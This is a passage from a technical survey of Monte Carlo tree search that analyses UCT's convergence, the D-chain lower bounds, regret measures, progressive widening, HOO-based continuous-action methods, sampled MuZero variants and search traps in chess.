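with constants that they adjust from level to level. They show that averages with polynomially small deviations at one level produce averages with polynomially small deviations at the next, so the induction goes through. After N simulations the error in the root's value is at most $\delta\varepsilon_0 + O(N^{-1/2})$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the error in the scores at the bottom of the tree and δ is a factor below 1 that depends on the depth. More simulations remove only the second term.

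A power of N sends the planner back to neglected actions much more often. The table gives the approximate number of visits an action must have before its bonus falls to 0.1, with all constants other than UCT's 2 set to 1:

| Total visits N | UCT | Bonus of Shah and colleagues | AlphaGo-style bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2,800 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 3,700 | 1 million | 100,000 |
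| 10 billion | 4,600 | 10 million | 1 million |

Shah and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero's bonus, which scales as $N^{1/2}/N_i$, is qualitatively similar to theirs. They show that the published argument does not prove that UCT with a logarithmic bonus converges, but they do not show that it fails to converge.

### The D-chain

A planner that is guaranteed to converge in the limit may still take a long time to do so. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) introduces the D-chain, a problem designed to make convergence extremely slow. At each of D steps, the agent can exit or continue. The reward for exiting falls a little with each step, and continuing to the end gives the highest reward. With D = 20, exiting immediately gives a reward of 0.95, exiting after one step gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 for the last exit. Continuing all 20 times gives 1.

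Every early result therefore makes exiting look better. If the agent goes on once and then acts at random, it averages about 0.85, compared with 0.95 for exiting. The same comparison repeats at every later step, so only the exploration bonus can lead the planner to the end.

Consider the moment just before the planner first reaches the end, and let $N_d$ be the number of rollouts so far that have passed through node d, the position after going on d times. To get there, the planner must now choose to go on at every node. At node d − 1 the exit has an average of exactly 1 − d/D. Going on has never paid more than the next exit, 1 − (d+1)/D, so its average trails by at least 1/D. The bonus for going on must make up the difference. In the AlphaGo-style formula with equal priors, write c for $c_{\text{puct}}/2$. Then

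$$c\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{d-1}}}{N_d + 1} \ge \frac{1}{D}, \quad\text{and so}\quad N_{d-1} \ge \left(\frac{N_d}{cD}\right)^2.$$

The number of visits each node needs is, up to a constant factor, the square of the number of visits to the next node. Squaring even a modest number twenty times in a row would make it enormous.

But squaring a number makes it larger only if it exceeds 1. Near the end of the chain, $N_d$ is about 2, so $N_d/(cD)$ is a small fraction and the inequality imposes almost no constraint. Coquelin and Munos overlooked this. For the bonus $\sqrt{\sqrt{N}/N_i}$, they correctly derived $N_{d-1} \ge N_d^2/D^4$, but when they chained the steps together they divided by $D^{4(1+2+3+\dots)}$ instead of the $D^{4(1+2+4+\dots)}$ that repeated squaring gives. With the correct exponent, their bound drops below one visit. Their example of at least $10^{156{,}837}$ rollouts for D = 20 depends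 on this error.

Orseau and Munos repaired the argument with a second inequality. Since the exit always has the higher average, the planner can prefer to go on only if it has already tried the exit at least as often. Each node therefore has at least twice as many visits as the next. Counting back from the end, the visits first double at each level, and once they are numerous enough, squaring takes over. For c = 2 and D = 20 this happens at node 8, which has at least $2^{12}$ = 4,096 visits. From there the minimum numbers of visits are:

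| Node | Minimum visits |
|---|---|
| 8 | 4,096 |
| 7 | 10,486 |
| 6 | 68,720 |
| 5 | 3.0 million |
| 4 | 5.4 billion |
| 3 | $1.9 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 2 | $2.1 \times 10^{29}$ |
| 1 | $2.9 \times 10^{55}$ |
| 0 (root) | $5.2 \times 10^{107}$ |

Orseau and Munos condense this calculation into a formula. The number of rollouts before an AlphaGo-style search first reaches the end is at least

$$2^{2^{k}}, \qquad k = \lfloor D - 1 - 2\log_2(cD) \rfloor.$$

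For c = 2 and D = 20, k is 8 and the bound is $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. This bound is smaller than the last entry in the table because the formula rounds down in intermediate steps. Breadth-first search needs about $2^{20}$ steps.

For the bonus of Coquelin and Munos, the same reasoning gives $k = \lfloor D - 2 - 4\log_2 D \rfloor$. UCT's own bonus does even worse in long chains. The logarithm turns the squaring step into

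$$N_{d-1} \ge \exp\left(\frac{N_d}{2D^2}\right),$$

so the bound is a tower of $\lfloor D - 3\log_2 D - 3 \rfloor$ nested exponentials. The formulas give these values:

| Bonus | D | Rollouts, at least | Breadth-first steps, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo-style, c = 2 | 20 | $2^{256}$ | $2^{20}$ |
| $\sqrt{\sqrt{N}/N_i}$ | 25 | $2^{16}$ | $2^{25}$ |
| $\sqrt{\sqrt{N}/N_i}$ | 26 | $2^{32}$ | $2^{26}$ |
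| $\sqrt{\sqrt{N}/N_i}$ | 30 | $2^{256}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| UCT | 16 | $e^{32} \approx 8 \times 10^{13}$ | $2^{16}$ |

At D = 20, the tower for UCT already has four levels, and evaluating two of them gives a number with more than 100 trillion digits.

The examples in the latest version of the paper (17 May 2024) are higher than these values and do not follow from the paper's formulas. That version gives $2^{2048}$ for the AlphaGo-style search at D = 20 and $2^{1024}$ for the bonus $\sqrt{\sqrt{N}/N_i}$ at D = 25. The $2^{16}$ in the table is less than breadth-first search needs, but the condensed formula is very loose in this case. Chaining the inequalities level by level gives about $3 \times 10^{12}$ rollouts, far more than breadth-first search needs.

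The bonus $\sqrt{\sqrt{N}/N_i}$ is the same as $N^{1/4}/N_i^{1/2}$, the form for which Shah and colleagues proved convergence. The two results are compatible because an error of order $N^{-1/2}$ can include a constant that depends on the depth, with no limit on its size. Coquelin and Munos describe the period before the good behaviour begins as a "transitory phase" that may last a very long time.

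They trace the problem to the bonus. A node's average plus its bonus should be an upper bound on the node's true value, but the average includes all the bad choices the planner made below the node while it was still learning, so the sum can be well below the true value. They propose a version of UCT whose bonus grows exponentially with the number of steps remaining, and prove that its cumulative regret is at most of order $(1+\sqrt2)^D\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The larger bonus makes the search very cautious. For the first choice in a 20-step problem, the multiplier on the bonus is about 32 million, so the planner samples both actions almost equally for a very long time, even if one leads only to rewards of 0 and the other only to rewards of 1.

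### How far the lower bounds reach

The calculation assumes that the planner keeps revisiting exits after their results are known. In a deterministic problem, it could instead mark each finished branch and avoid it. Orseau and Munos concede that their bounds would not apply to such an algorithm. In the D-chain, it would exhaust each exit after one visit and soon have to continue along the chain. To prevent this, they suggest replacing each exit with an infinite subtree, which could never be marked as finished. They did not analyse chains with random outcomes, which would make the proof much harder.

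They also give both actions a prior of one half. A trained network's prior could remove the problem or make it far worse, depending on whether the network has learned to favour going on, the right action, over the exits. In the same calculation for D = 20 and $c_{\text{puct}}$ = 4, a prior of 0.9 for going on means that the visits need to grow by only about 11% per level instead of doubling. They never become numerous enough for squaring to matter, and the inequalities require a few dozen rollouts at most. With a prior of 0.1 for going on, the visits grow tenfold per level, squaring dominates the growth almost at once, and the minimum exceeds $2^{100{,}000}$.

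Few real problems contain 20 misleading choices in a row, and UCT does well on trees without such a pattern. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested it on random game trees in which each move adds a random amount to a running total and the sign of the total decides the winner. The number of rollouts UCT needed to find the right move grew roughly as $B^{D/2}$, for B moves per position and depth D, which is about the same as alpha-beta. They got this result with a bonus adjusted for these deterministic games, not with the plain formula.

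A single misleading reward can still be expensive. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) considers a binary tree in which one of the root's two actions immediately reveals a reward α, while the best reward, 1, lies d levels down on the other side, with nothing but zeros before it. An AlphaGo-style search with equal priors must visit at least $2^{d-1}$ nodes on the empty side before it finds the best reward. All that time the average there is 0, so the bonus alone has to exceed α. With $c_{\text{puct}}$ = 2 this requires

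$$N \ge \left(\alpha\, 2^{d-1}\right)^2.$$

For α = 0.5 and d = 20, that is about 69 billion rollouts, while breadth-first search needs at most 2.1 million steps. This is one step of the squaring in the D-chain, and it arises wherever a tree has a modest reward early on and a better one deep down.

Some searches avoid the squaring. Levin tree search visits the paths of a tree roughly in order of their probability under a policy. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* extends it by starting an additional search at each promising node, such as one with a reward, and dividing the time among the searches according to fixed weights. The search from the root always keeps its share of the time, so misleading rewards can slow it only in proportion to their total weight. In the D-chain, this method finds the end within $(D+1)\,2^D$ steps, or about 22 million for D = 20. If the best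 reward instead lies at depth 20, below the exit halfway along the chain, the reward at that exit helps guide the search, which finishes within about 43,000 steps. The method works only for deterministic problems, and the paper does not claim that it beats MCTS in general.

### Regret during the search and in the final choice

The bounds above count rollouts until the planner first finds the best reward. Coquelin and Munos state them as bounds on cumulative regret, the total reward lost over all rollouts compared with always following the best path. The right measure for a planner is simple regret, the expected loss from the one action it finally selects, because its rollouts are simulated and a bad one uses only computing time. Cumulative regret suits a gambler, who pays for every pull of a bad arm.

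Tolpin and Shimony (2014), in *Doing Better Than UCT*, argue that UCT therefore optimizes the wrong quantity at the root. Suppose two actions win 60% and 50% of the time, and the planner has 1,000 rollouts. Giving 900 to the better action and 100 to the other loses about 10 wins compared with giving all 1,000 to the better one. Giving 500 to each loses about 50. But the equal split makes the final choice much more reliable. An average over 100 rollouts is noisy, so under a normal approximation the planner picks the worse action about 2.9% of the time after the uneven split, compared with 0.07% after the equal split. Tolpin and Shimony cite a result by Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz that, in many cases, a smaller cumulative regret means a larger simple regret.

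Tolpin and Shimony compare UCT's rule with ½-greedy sampling, which gives half of the rollouts to the action that currently looks best and spreads the rest over the others. Their bound on the simple regret falls exponentially with the number of rollouts for ½-greedy sampling, but only polynomially for UCT's rule. For two actions with a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 rollouts, the ½-greedy bound is about 0.002. The bound for UCT's rule, if its constant α is 2 as in the UCT formula, is about 0.36, which is uninformative because no choice can lose more than 0.2. Both are upper bounds, and the paper omits the proofs, so the comparison only suggests a difference in performance.

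Below the root, the planner is estimating what a position is worth rather than choosing an action to carry out, and every bad rollout lowers that estimate. Tolpin and Shimony therefore keep UCT's rule there and change only the selection at the root. One version uses ½-greedy sampling at the root, and another replaces the logarithm in the bonus with a square root. On random trees with 16 or 64 actions at the root, at least one of the two versions always had lower regret than UCT, and the advantage grew with the number of actions. UCT also did worse on a sailing problem, in which a boat must find the best route across a lake while the wind changes, and it was more sensitive to the constant in its bonus. Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, similarly conclude that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for agents that plan each decision as it comes up.

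However, better sampling at the root doesn't solve the D-chain. In the 20-step example, dividing the rollouts equally at the root would eliminate only the last squaring, and node 1 would still need at least $2.9 \times 10^{55}$ visits.

The distinction also changes how serious the D-chain's failure looks. Until the planner finds the end of the chain, it selects the first exit, which gives a reward of 0.95 instead of 1. Its cumulative regret becomes enormous because it makes this small mistake in so many rollouts, but an agent that acts on the planner's final choice loses only 0.05.

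Halving the reward at every exit, while keeping the reward at the end at 1, makes the final loss large. The first exit now gives 0.475, so a planner that never finds the end loses more than half of the available reward. Each exit still gives more than the next one, now by 1/(2D), and the same derivation applies with 2D in place of D in the squaring step. For c = 2 and D = 20, an AlphaGo-style search with equal priors needs at least $2^{64}$ rollouts, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, to find the end. At a million rollouts per second, that would take more than 500,000 years.

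## Choosing which actions enter the search

The D-chain offers only two actions per step. In larger problems, the planner must first choose which actions to include in the tree. UCT's bonus divides by an action's number of visits, so an untried action has an infinite bonus, and UCT tries every action once before it compares any two. With a million actions, the first million rollouts try each action once. A continuous action, such as a steering angle, has infinitely many possible values, so UCT never finishes trying them all.

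One remedy is to replace the continuous range with a grid. *POLY-HOOT* (Mao, Xie and colleagues, 2020) notes that a coarse grid often misses the best action, while a fine one slows the search. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of things the agent controls. A robot with 17 joints and 10 settings for each has $10^{17}$ actions.

### Progressive widening

Progressive widening lets the number of actions at a node grow slowly with the number of visits. Lev-Yehudi, Novitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Gradient Monte Carlo Tree Search for Non-Parametric Continuous (PO)MDPs*, give the limit as $kN^\alpha$ actions after N visits, where k is positive and α lies between 0 and 1. While a node has fewer actions than this, the planner draws a new one. Otherwise it selects among those already there, by UCT's formula or a similar one. With k = 1, the limits are:

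| Visits N | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 10 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 31 | 1,000 | 31,622 |

At α = 0.5, the 101st action enters after 10,201 visits, when the average action has had about 100. A lower α gives better estimates of fewer actions. As in random shooting, it takes 299 draws to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one action from the top 1% of the proposal distribution. At α = 0.5, a node needs 89,401 visits to reach that many draws.

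Nodes deeper in the tree get far fewer actions. If 10,000 rollouts are spread evenly over 100 first actions, each first action has 100 visits and 10 follow-up actions. Each follow-up has 10 visits and 3 actions below it, and each of those has only one. UCT spreads its rollouts unevenly, so a branch that starts badly gets even fewer visits, and therefore fewer actions. For example, a planner that has drawn only one or two responses to the traffic on the valley road may not have drawn the right one.

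Random outcomes cause a similar problem. If the simulator returns a slightly different next state every time, no next state gets a second visit, and the tree cannot grow past the first step. Double progressive widening therefore limits outcomes as well as actions. The planner records another next state for an action only after enough further visits to that action (Xiao, Darvariu and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Process Aggregation for Root-Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search with Continuous Actions*). Until then, it returns to the next states it already has. With a constant of 1 and an exponent of 0.5, an action with 100 visits has 10 recorded outcomes with about 10 visits each. The planner can look further ahead from each of them, but it has drawn only 10 outcomes instead of 100. An outcome with a probability of 1% has a 9.6% chance of appearing in 10 draws, compared with 63% in 100 draws.

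Progressive widening determines when to add an action but not which one, as Mao and colleagues note. A well-known version by Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud draws new actions uniformly. Yang, Wei and Duvaud (2020), in *Continuous Control for Searching and Planning with a Learned Model*, draw them from a normal distribution whose mean and spread come from a neural network. This finds good actions sooner if the network predicts their location accurately. Kujanpää, Babadi and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Monte Carlo Graph Search*, say that progressive widening scales poorly to high-dimensional actions because the search space grows exponentially with both the number of dimensions and the planning horizon.

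Auger and colleagues also proved that double progressive widening converges. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (Jiang, Al-Kanj and Powell, 2017), the proof needs an assumption about how the planner samples actions, and proofs of this kind rely on exploring every node infinitely often. Jiang and colleagues propose a search that can leave actions out permanently. A decision maker who knew all the random events in advance could do at least as well as one who has to wait for them, so an action's average score with this foresight is an upper bound on its true value. If the bound is below the value of the best action so far, the planner need not add the action. This resembles alpha-beta pruning, except that the planner estimates the bounds from samples. Jiang and colleagues prove, only for finite sets of actions, that their search still converges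 to the best action at the root even if parts of the tree are never explored.

### Dividing the action space

Hierarchical optimistic optimization (HOO) uses earlier results to decide where to try the next action. Suppose the driver can leave at any moment in the next hour. HOO starts with the whole hour as one region and splits it into halves, quarters and so on, making the finest splits where scores are high. For a region after h splits, with average score $\hat\mu$ and T of the n rollouts so far, it computes

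$$U = \hat\mu + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{T}} + \nu_1 \rho^h.$$

The first two terms are the same as in UCT. The third accounts for untried actions in the region that may be better than those already tried. It shrinks with each split because ρ is below 1, and the constant $\nu_1$ reflects how fast scores can change from one action to the next.

HOO then tightens these bounds. The best departure time in a half-hour lies in one of its two quarter-hours, so the score of that time cannot exceed the larger of the two quarter-hours' bounds. If the half-hour has U = 1.14 and its quarters have bounds of 1.05 and 0.90, HOO uses 1.05 for the half-hour. To choose an action, it starts from the whole hour and keeps moving to the half with the higher bound until it reaches an unexplored region, where it takes any action.

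The tree search HOOT runs a separate HOO at every node. HOOT's bonus is logarithmic, so its theory has the same gap that Shah and colleagues found in UCT. POLY-HOOT replaces the logarithm with a power of n, as they did, and limits the number of splits. At the limit, the planner repeats the action it already tried in that region. The scores at a node keep changing as the search below it improves, and without the limit the planner could settle in a poor region before the scores stabilize.

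Mao and colleagues prove that, after n rollouts of depth D, the expected estimate of the root's value differs from the optimal value by at most

$$O(n^{-\zeta}) + \gamma^D \varepsilon_0,$$

where ζ lies between 0 and 1/2, γ is the discount factor and $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest error in the scores at depth D. More rollouts reduce only the first term. With γ = 0.9 and D = 20, about 12% of the scoring error can remain.

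However, the exponent ζ shrinks rapidly as the tree gets deeper. The theorem's conditions limit it to at most 1/2 for a one-step search, 1/6 for two steps, 1/42 for three and 1/1,806 for four. Halving the first term therefore takes at least $2^{42}$ (about 4 trillion) times as many rollouts in a three-step search, and at least $2^{1{,}806}$ times as many in a four-step search. Like the bound for UCT, this one may be very loose.

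The theorem also assumes deterministic transitions and a form of smoothness. Write f for the true score of an action, f* for the best score, and ℓ(x, y) for a measure of distance between two actions. For all actions x and y,

$$f^* - f(y) \le f^* - f(x) + \max\{f^* - f(x),\ \ell(x, y)\}.$$

If x is the best action, this means that y can lose at most ℓ(x, y). Scores may jump elsewhere, but they cannot drop suddenly near the best action, as they do when the best route runs along a cliff. Suppose steering settings run from 0 to 1, and a setting 0.01 away from the best one takes the car over the edge and loses 100 points. The assumption can still hold if ℓ is 10,000 times the difference between settings. But then $\nu_1$ must be about 10,000 too, and with ρ = 1/2 the third term takes 14 splits to fall below one point. Splitting the whole range that finely would produce 16,384 regions. A smaller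 $\nu_1$ makes the search faster, but the guarantee no longer applies.

Mao and colleagues found that fine resolution mattered even on a simple task, a version of CartPole with stronger gravity, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. POLY-HOOT scored 42.45 with at most two splits, 63.27 with at most six, and 77.85 with at most eight, the highest score of any method. Each decision took 0.05 seconds with two splits and 1.03 seconds with eight. On LunarLander, a landing task with a larger action space, POLY-HOOT averaged −3, compared with −23 for HOOT and −43 for progressive widening, but the standard deviations over 40 runs ranged from 44 to 80. Yang and colleagues chose progressive widening over HOO because HOO's running time grows with the square of the number of rollouts.

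### Random outcomes and the power mean

Dam (2025), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search*, extends this guarantee to problems with random outcomes. His algorithm, Stochastic-Power-HOOT, keeps the HOO trees and the polynomial bonus but changes how a node combines the values of its actions. Ordinary MCTS averages them in proportion to their visits. Dam uses a power mean,

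$$\hat V = \left(\sum_a \frac{N_a}{N}\, \hat Q_a^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $\hat Q_a$ is the estimated value of action a, $N_a$ is its number of visits, and here p is a setting of at least 1. For two equally visited actions worth 0.2 and 0.8, the result is 0.50 with p = 1, 0.58 with p = 2 and 0.73 with p = 8. As p grows it approaches the maximum, so early visits to poor actions lower the node's value less.

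The error again shrinks as $n^{-\zeta}$, where ζ is between 0 and 1/2 and depends on the depth and the algorithm's settings. The estimate converges to the best value for a search of depth D that uses the given scores at the end. This value can differ from the true optimum by up to $\gamma^D$ times the largest scoring error. The proof assumes a finite number of states, continuous actions, rewards between 0 and a fixed maximum, and the same smoothness condition as POLY-HOOT. A robot's positions and speeds are continuous, so the finite-state assumption excludes most of the robotics problems that motivate the work.

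The experiments added noise to actions, transitions and observations. On MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, Stochastic-Power-HOOT scored 27.3 and every other method scored about 0. On a simulated humanoid with 17-dimensional actions, Stochastic-Power-HOOT's best setting scored −44.1, hardly different from POLY-HOOT's −44.4, while progressive widening scored −89.7.

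Power means need positive inputs, so Dam shifted and rescaled the rewards, then replaced any value below 0.01 with 0.01. This replacement can change which policies are optimal if some rewards fall below 0.01, although Dam states that the optimal policies are preserved. With a shift of 10, for example, losses of 11 and 1,000 both become 0.01, so the planner treats them as equally bad.

Xiao and colleagues use smoothness differently, to choose actions the planner has never simulated. They run eight searches in parallel, fit a smooth curve through the values of the well-visited actions, and pick the action where the curve is highest. Across six environments, this did better overall than earlier ways of combining parallel searches, with the largest advantage when rollouts were few. The method is risky where values change abruptly. If a robot has tried only routes to the left and right of a pillar,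 the curve can assign a high value to the route straight into the pillar.

### Candidates from a learned policy

When most actions are useless, a learned policy supplies better candidates than a uniform distribution. MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo that plans with a learned model, originally considered every action at each node. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which searches over a small random subset. According to *Efficient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning by Planning* (2024), the planner draws a new subset from a proposal distribution β, based on the policy prior, whenever it expands a node.

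MuZero trains its policy to imitate the results of its own searches, and searching only a subset of actions distorts those results. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* corrects for this by multiplying each action's share of the search visits by $\hat\beta/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the action's proposal probability and $\hat\beta$ is its share of the draws. Suppose the planner makes 20 draws and an action has a proposal probability of 0.01. The action is missing from 82% of searches. When it is drawn once, its share of the draws is 0.05, so its visit share is multiplied by five. The factor averages 1 over all searches, which keeps rare actions from disappearing from the training target just because the planner seldom draws them. But the planner still cannot choose the action in the 82% of searches that omit it, however good it is.

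Search can make the policy worse if it visits too few actions. Suppose three actions have priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 0, 0 and 1. Following the policy gives an average value of 0.1, but a planner that spends its only two simulations on the two most likely actions gets 0. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) identifies this failure in AlphaZero, the version of AlphaGo for several board games, and proposes sampling the root actions without replacement. To draw this sample, its algorithms, Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, add a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each action's log-probability and keep the actions with the largest sums.

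In the example, two draws without replacement include the good action 29% of the time, compared with 19% with replacement, so choosing the better of the two gives an average of 0.29. If the planner knows the exact values of the sampled actions, choosing the best one always does at least as well on average as the policy, because the first draw is an ordinary draw from the policy and the best action in the sample is at least as good as the first. The policy's average may still be far below the value of the best available action. Danihelka and colleagues report that their algorithms match the state of the art on Go, chess and Atari games and, with few simulations, do much better than earlier versions.

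*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, groups Sampled MuZero with Stochastic MuZero, which adds chance outcomes to the learned model, and LightZero, a toolkit for comparing such systems on a wider range of decision problems. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues keep sampling new actions but also adjust existing ones to raise their estimated value. This improves a candidate near a good action, but small steps may not reach one that is far away.

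### Training a generator for the whole set

A good policy may not be a good source of candidate actions. Suppose one generator proposes two actions worth 0.6 each, and another proposes one worth 0.9 and one worth 0.1. The first has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.5, but a planner that can identify the better action in each set will do better with the second. Ahmad, Lelis and Bowling (2020), in *Marginal Utility for Planning in Continuous or Large Discrete Action Spaces*, argue that training a policy to match a planner's choices implicitly maximises the average value of the candidates, when it should maximise the value of the best one.

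Maximising the best candidate directly works poorly with gradient-based training, because only the best candidate gets any signal. They instead reward each candidate for its marginal utility, the amount by which it improves on all the candidates before it:

$$Q(a_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{m} \max\left\{0,\; Q(a_i) - \max_{j<i} Q(a_j)\right\}.$$

Here m is the number of candidates and $Q(a_i)$ is the value of the i-th candidate. For values of 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, the gains are 0.4, 0.3, 0 and 0.2. The gains add up to the maximum value, 0.9, but three candidates now get a training signal instead of one. The training treats earlier candidates as fixed when it computes a gain, because otherwise the generator could increase later gains by making earlier candidates worse.

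Ahmad and colleagues tested the method on the last shot of an end in curling, where the planner chooses a speed and an angle and the throw is imprecise. They used 3,072 positions and simulated every chosen shot 1,000 times. With a standard bandit planner, their generator gained more than 0.15 points per shot over earlier policy-based methods, or more than a point over a ten-end game. It also beat three hand-written generators that encode detailed knowledge of curling. In a second game, with a million possible actions and only eight candidates, training for marginal utility and training directly for the maximum did equally well, and both clearly beat a trained policy. All these tests involved a single decision, so they do not show how well the method works at every node of a deep tree.

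The policy's curling candidates clustered in one part of the action space, while the marginal-utility generator's candidates covered different parts. The bandit planner could not find a shot outside the cluster because it chose only among the candidates. A planner that adds new actions near the ones it has tried could eventually leave the cluster, but it might need many samples. The marginal-utility objective does not penalize bad candidates. A set of one excellent action and 31 disastrous ones gets the same value as a set of 32 excellent actions, so safety depends on the planner scoring all of them correctly.

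### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, and lost only the fourth. The turning point of that game was Lee's move 78, a wedge in the middle of the board. According to DeepMind's web page on AlphaGo, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. The policy network could estimate such a probability because DeepMind had trained it to predict human experts' moves. Jiang and colleagues report that the training set contained 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games.

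If the opponent's usual reply averages 0.3 and untried replies start at 0, the AlphaGo-style formula with $c_{\text{puct}}$ = 2 would take about 2.3 million visits to the position before first trying a reply with a prior this low. AlphaGo's actual settings differed, but any search that relies on the prior has this weakness. A network trained on human games assigns low probabilities to moves that humans rarely play, and some of those moves are very strong.

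The low prior does not fully explain the defeat. During the game Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. The value network, which estimates the chance of winning, still gave AlphaGo about 70% at that point, and the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. Lee's wedge was already on the board by move 79, so the search no longer had to find it. Either the search missed some of the moves that followed, or the network misjudged the positions they led to, or both. We cannot tell which from Hassabis's posts. The game is therefore a clear example of a decisive reply with a very low prior, but weaker evidence that AlphaGo lost because its search had left that reply out.

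### What the convergence guarantees cover

If a planner chooses from a fixed list of candidates, more rollouts can't lead it to an action better than the best one on the list. Progressive widening removes this limit if the planner keeps drawing from a distribution that gives every region a positive probability, but reaching a particular region can still take very many visits. A region with probability f takes 1/f draws on average to come up, and with k = 1 and α = 0.5 the node needs about $1/f^2$ visits to make that many draws. For f = 0.0001, this is 100 million visits. A normal distribution gives every region some probability, but drawing a value more than six standard deviations above the mean takes about $10^{18}$ visits.

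Under HOO's smoothness assumption, the planner can use scores from nearby actions to bound how high the scores in a region could be, even if it hasn't yet sampled a good action there. It keeps returning to the region while the bound is high. If scores change faster than $\nu_1$ and ρ allow, the bound can be too low, and the planner can miss a narrow peak between two poor actions.

When the values may not be smooth, mixing uniform draws into a learned policy's proposals sets a minimum for f. With 5% uniform draws, each proposal has a probability of at least 0.0005 of landing in a region that makes up 1% of the action space, so the planner needs about 4 million visits to a node to try an action from that region there.

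## Short refutations that averaging hides

A planner can try the opponent's winning reply and still overrate the move that allows it. UCT tries every reply at least once in a position that it keeps visiting, so its search includes the refutation. But it scores a move by the average of all rollouts through that move, so one losing line hardly lowers the score when most continuations are harmless.

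### Traps and how averaging dilutes them

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, call the position after such a move a search trap. Its level measures how quickly the opponent, who is to move, can force a win:

- In a level-1 trap, the opponent has a move that wins at once.
- In a level-k trap, for k = 3, 5, 7 and so on, the opponent has a move after which every reply leads to a trap of level k − 2 or lower.

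Here k counts both sides' moves, as in the paper's experiments, although the paper's formal definition counts only the winner's. In a level-5 trap, then, the opponent wins with its third move. A player is at risk wherever at least one legal move leads into a trap. Minimax search, which takes the maximum value at the player's turns and the minimum at the opponent's, finds every level-k trap if it looks k + 1 moves ahead.

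Suppose White can capture a pawn or play a quiet move, and wins half of all random games after the quiet move. After the capture, Black has ten replies. Nine are harmless, but the tenth forces a win, because whichever of ten answers White chooses, one of Black's next ten moves is mate. White wins 60% of the random games that avoid this mate. A random Black player finds both winning moves in one game out of 100 on average, so the capture averages 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. Averaging therefore ranks the capture higher, while minimax assumes Black's best replies and gives the capture its true value of 0.

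The dilution gets worse as the forced win gets longer:

| Trap level | Random games that find the win | Average score of the capture | Positions minimax checks after the capture | With ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 0.594 | 1,110 | 21 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5994 | 111,110 | 221 |
| 7 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.59994 | 11,111,110 | 2,221 |

UCT does better than plain averaging because it tries Black's replies more often when they score badly for White. At first, though, the averages differ too little to guide it much. In the level-3 trap, White averages 0.54 in random games after Black's winning reply and 0.6 after the others. In the level-5 trap the gap is only 0.006, a tenth as large, so detecting it takes about 100 times as many rollouts. Minimax without pruning also has to examine 100 times as many positions to search two moves deeper, but its answer is then exact.

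UCT's average stays too high even after the planner has found the forced win, because the earlier rollouts still count. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, derive how long the correction takes. If a node has n visits and an average of v, and every later rollout scores 1, the average reaches a target τ after

$$n\,\frac{\tau - v}{1 - \tau}$$

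more visits. Suppose the pawn capture has had 1,000 rollouts, which average 0.4 from Black's side. Black's average needs 200 further wins in a row to reach 0.5, the value of the quiet move, and 11,000 to reach 0.95. The ranking of the two moves can therefore change long before the score is right.

The same paper tests this on artificial binary trees of depth 20, with scores from −1 to 1. One move at the root gives the player a forced win, and the other gives the opponent a forced win. Apart from the planted winning lines, the end positions average 0 on the winning side and 0.5 on the losing side, so the losing move looks better at first. When the player's winning line was short and the first samples were misleading, UCT took an average of 148 iterations to settle on a high value for the root if the opponent's win was also short, and 3,800 if it was deep in the tree. UCT recovered in these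 trees, but a planner that had to move earlier could have chosen the losing move.

### Traps in chess

To find out how common traps are, Ramanujan and colleagues took 200 games between grandmasters and 200 semi-random games, in which each move was random with probability 1/3 and otherwise chosen using GNU Chess's evaluation function. They stopped each game after 15, 31, 47 and 63 plies (a ply is one move by one side) and searched for traps. At ply 47, about 12% of the grandmaster positions contained a trap of level 5 or lower. For the semi-random games, the figure was as high as 15%.

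A position counts if even one legal move loses quickly, and many such moves would not tempt a competent player. The frequency therefore matters only if the planner has trouble recognising the bad move. Ramanujan and colleagues tested this on one position for each trap level. They gave UCT as many nodes as minimax needs to find the trap and recorded its values on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1:

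| Trap level | UCT's best move | Minimax's best move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

The trap move should have a value of −1 in every row. UCT still ranked another move first on all four boards, so it would have avoided these traps. But on the level-5 board that move led the trap move by 0.010 on a scale two units wide, and four boards are too few to estimate how often UCT would choose wrongly.

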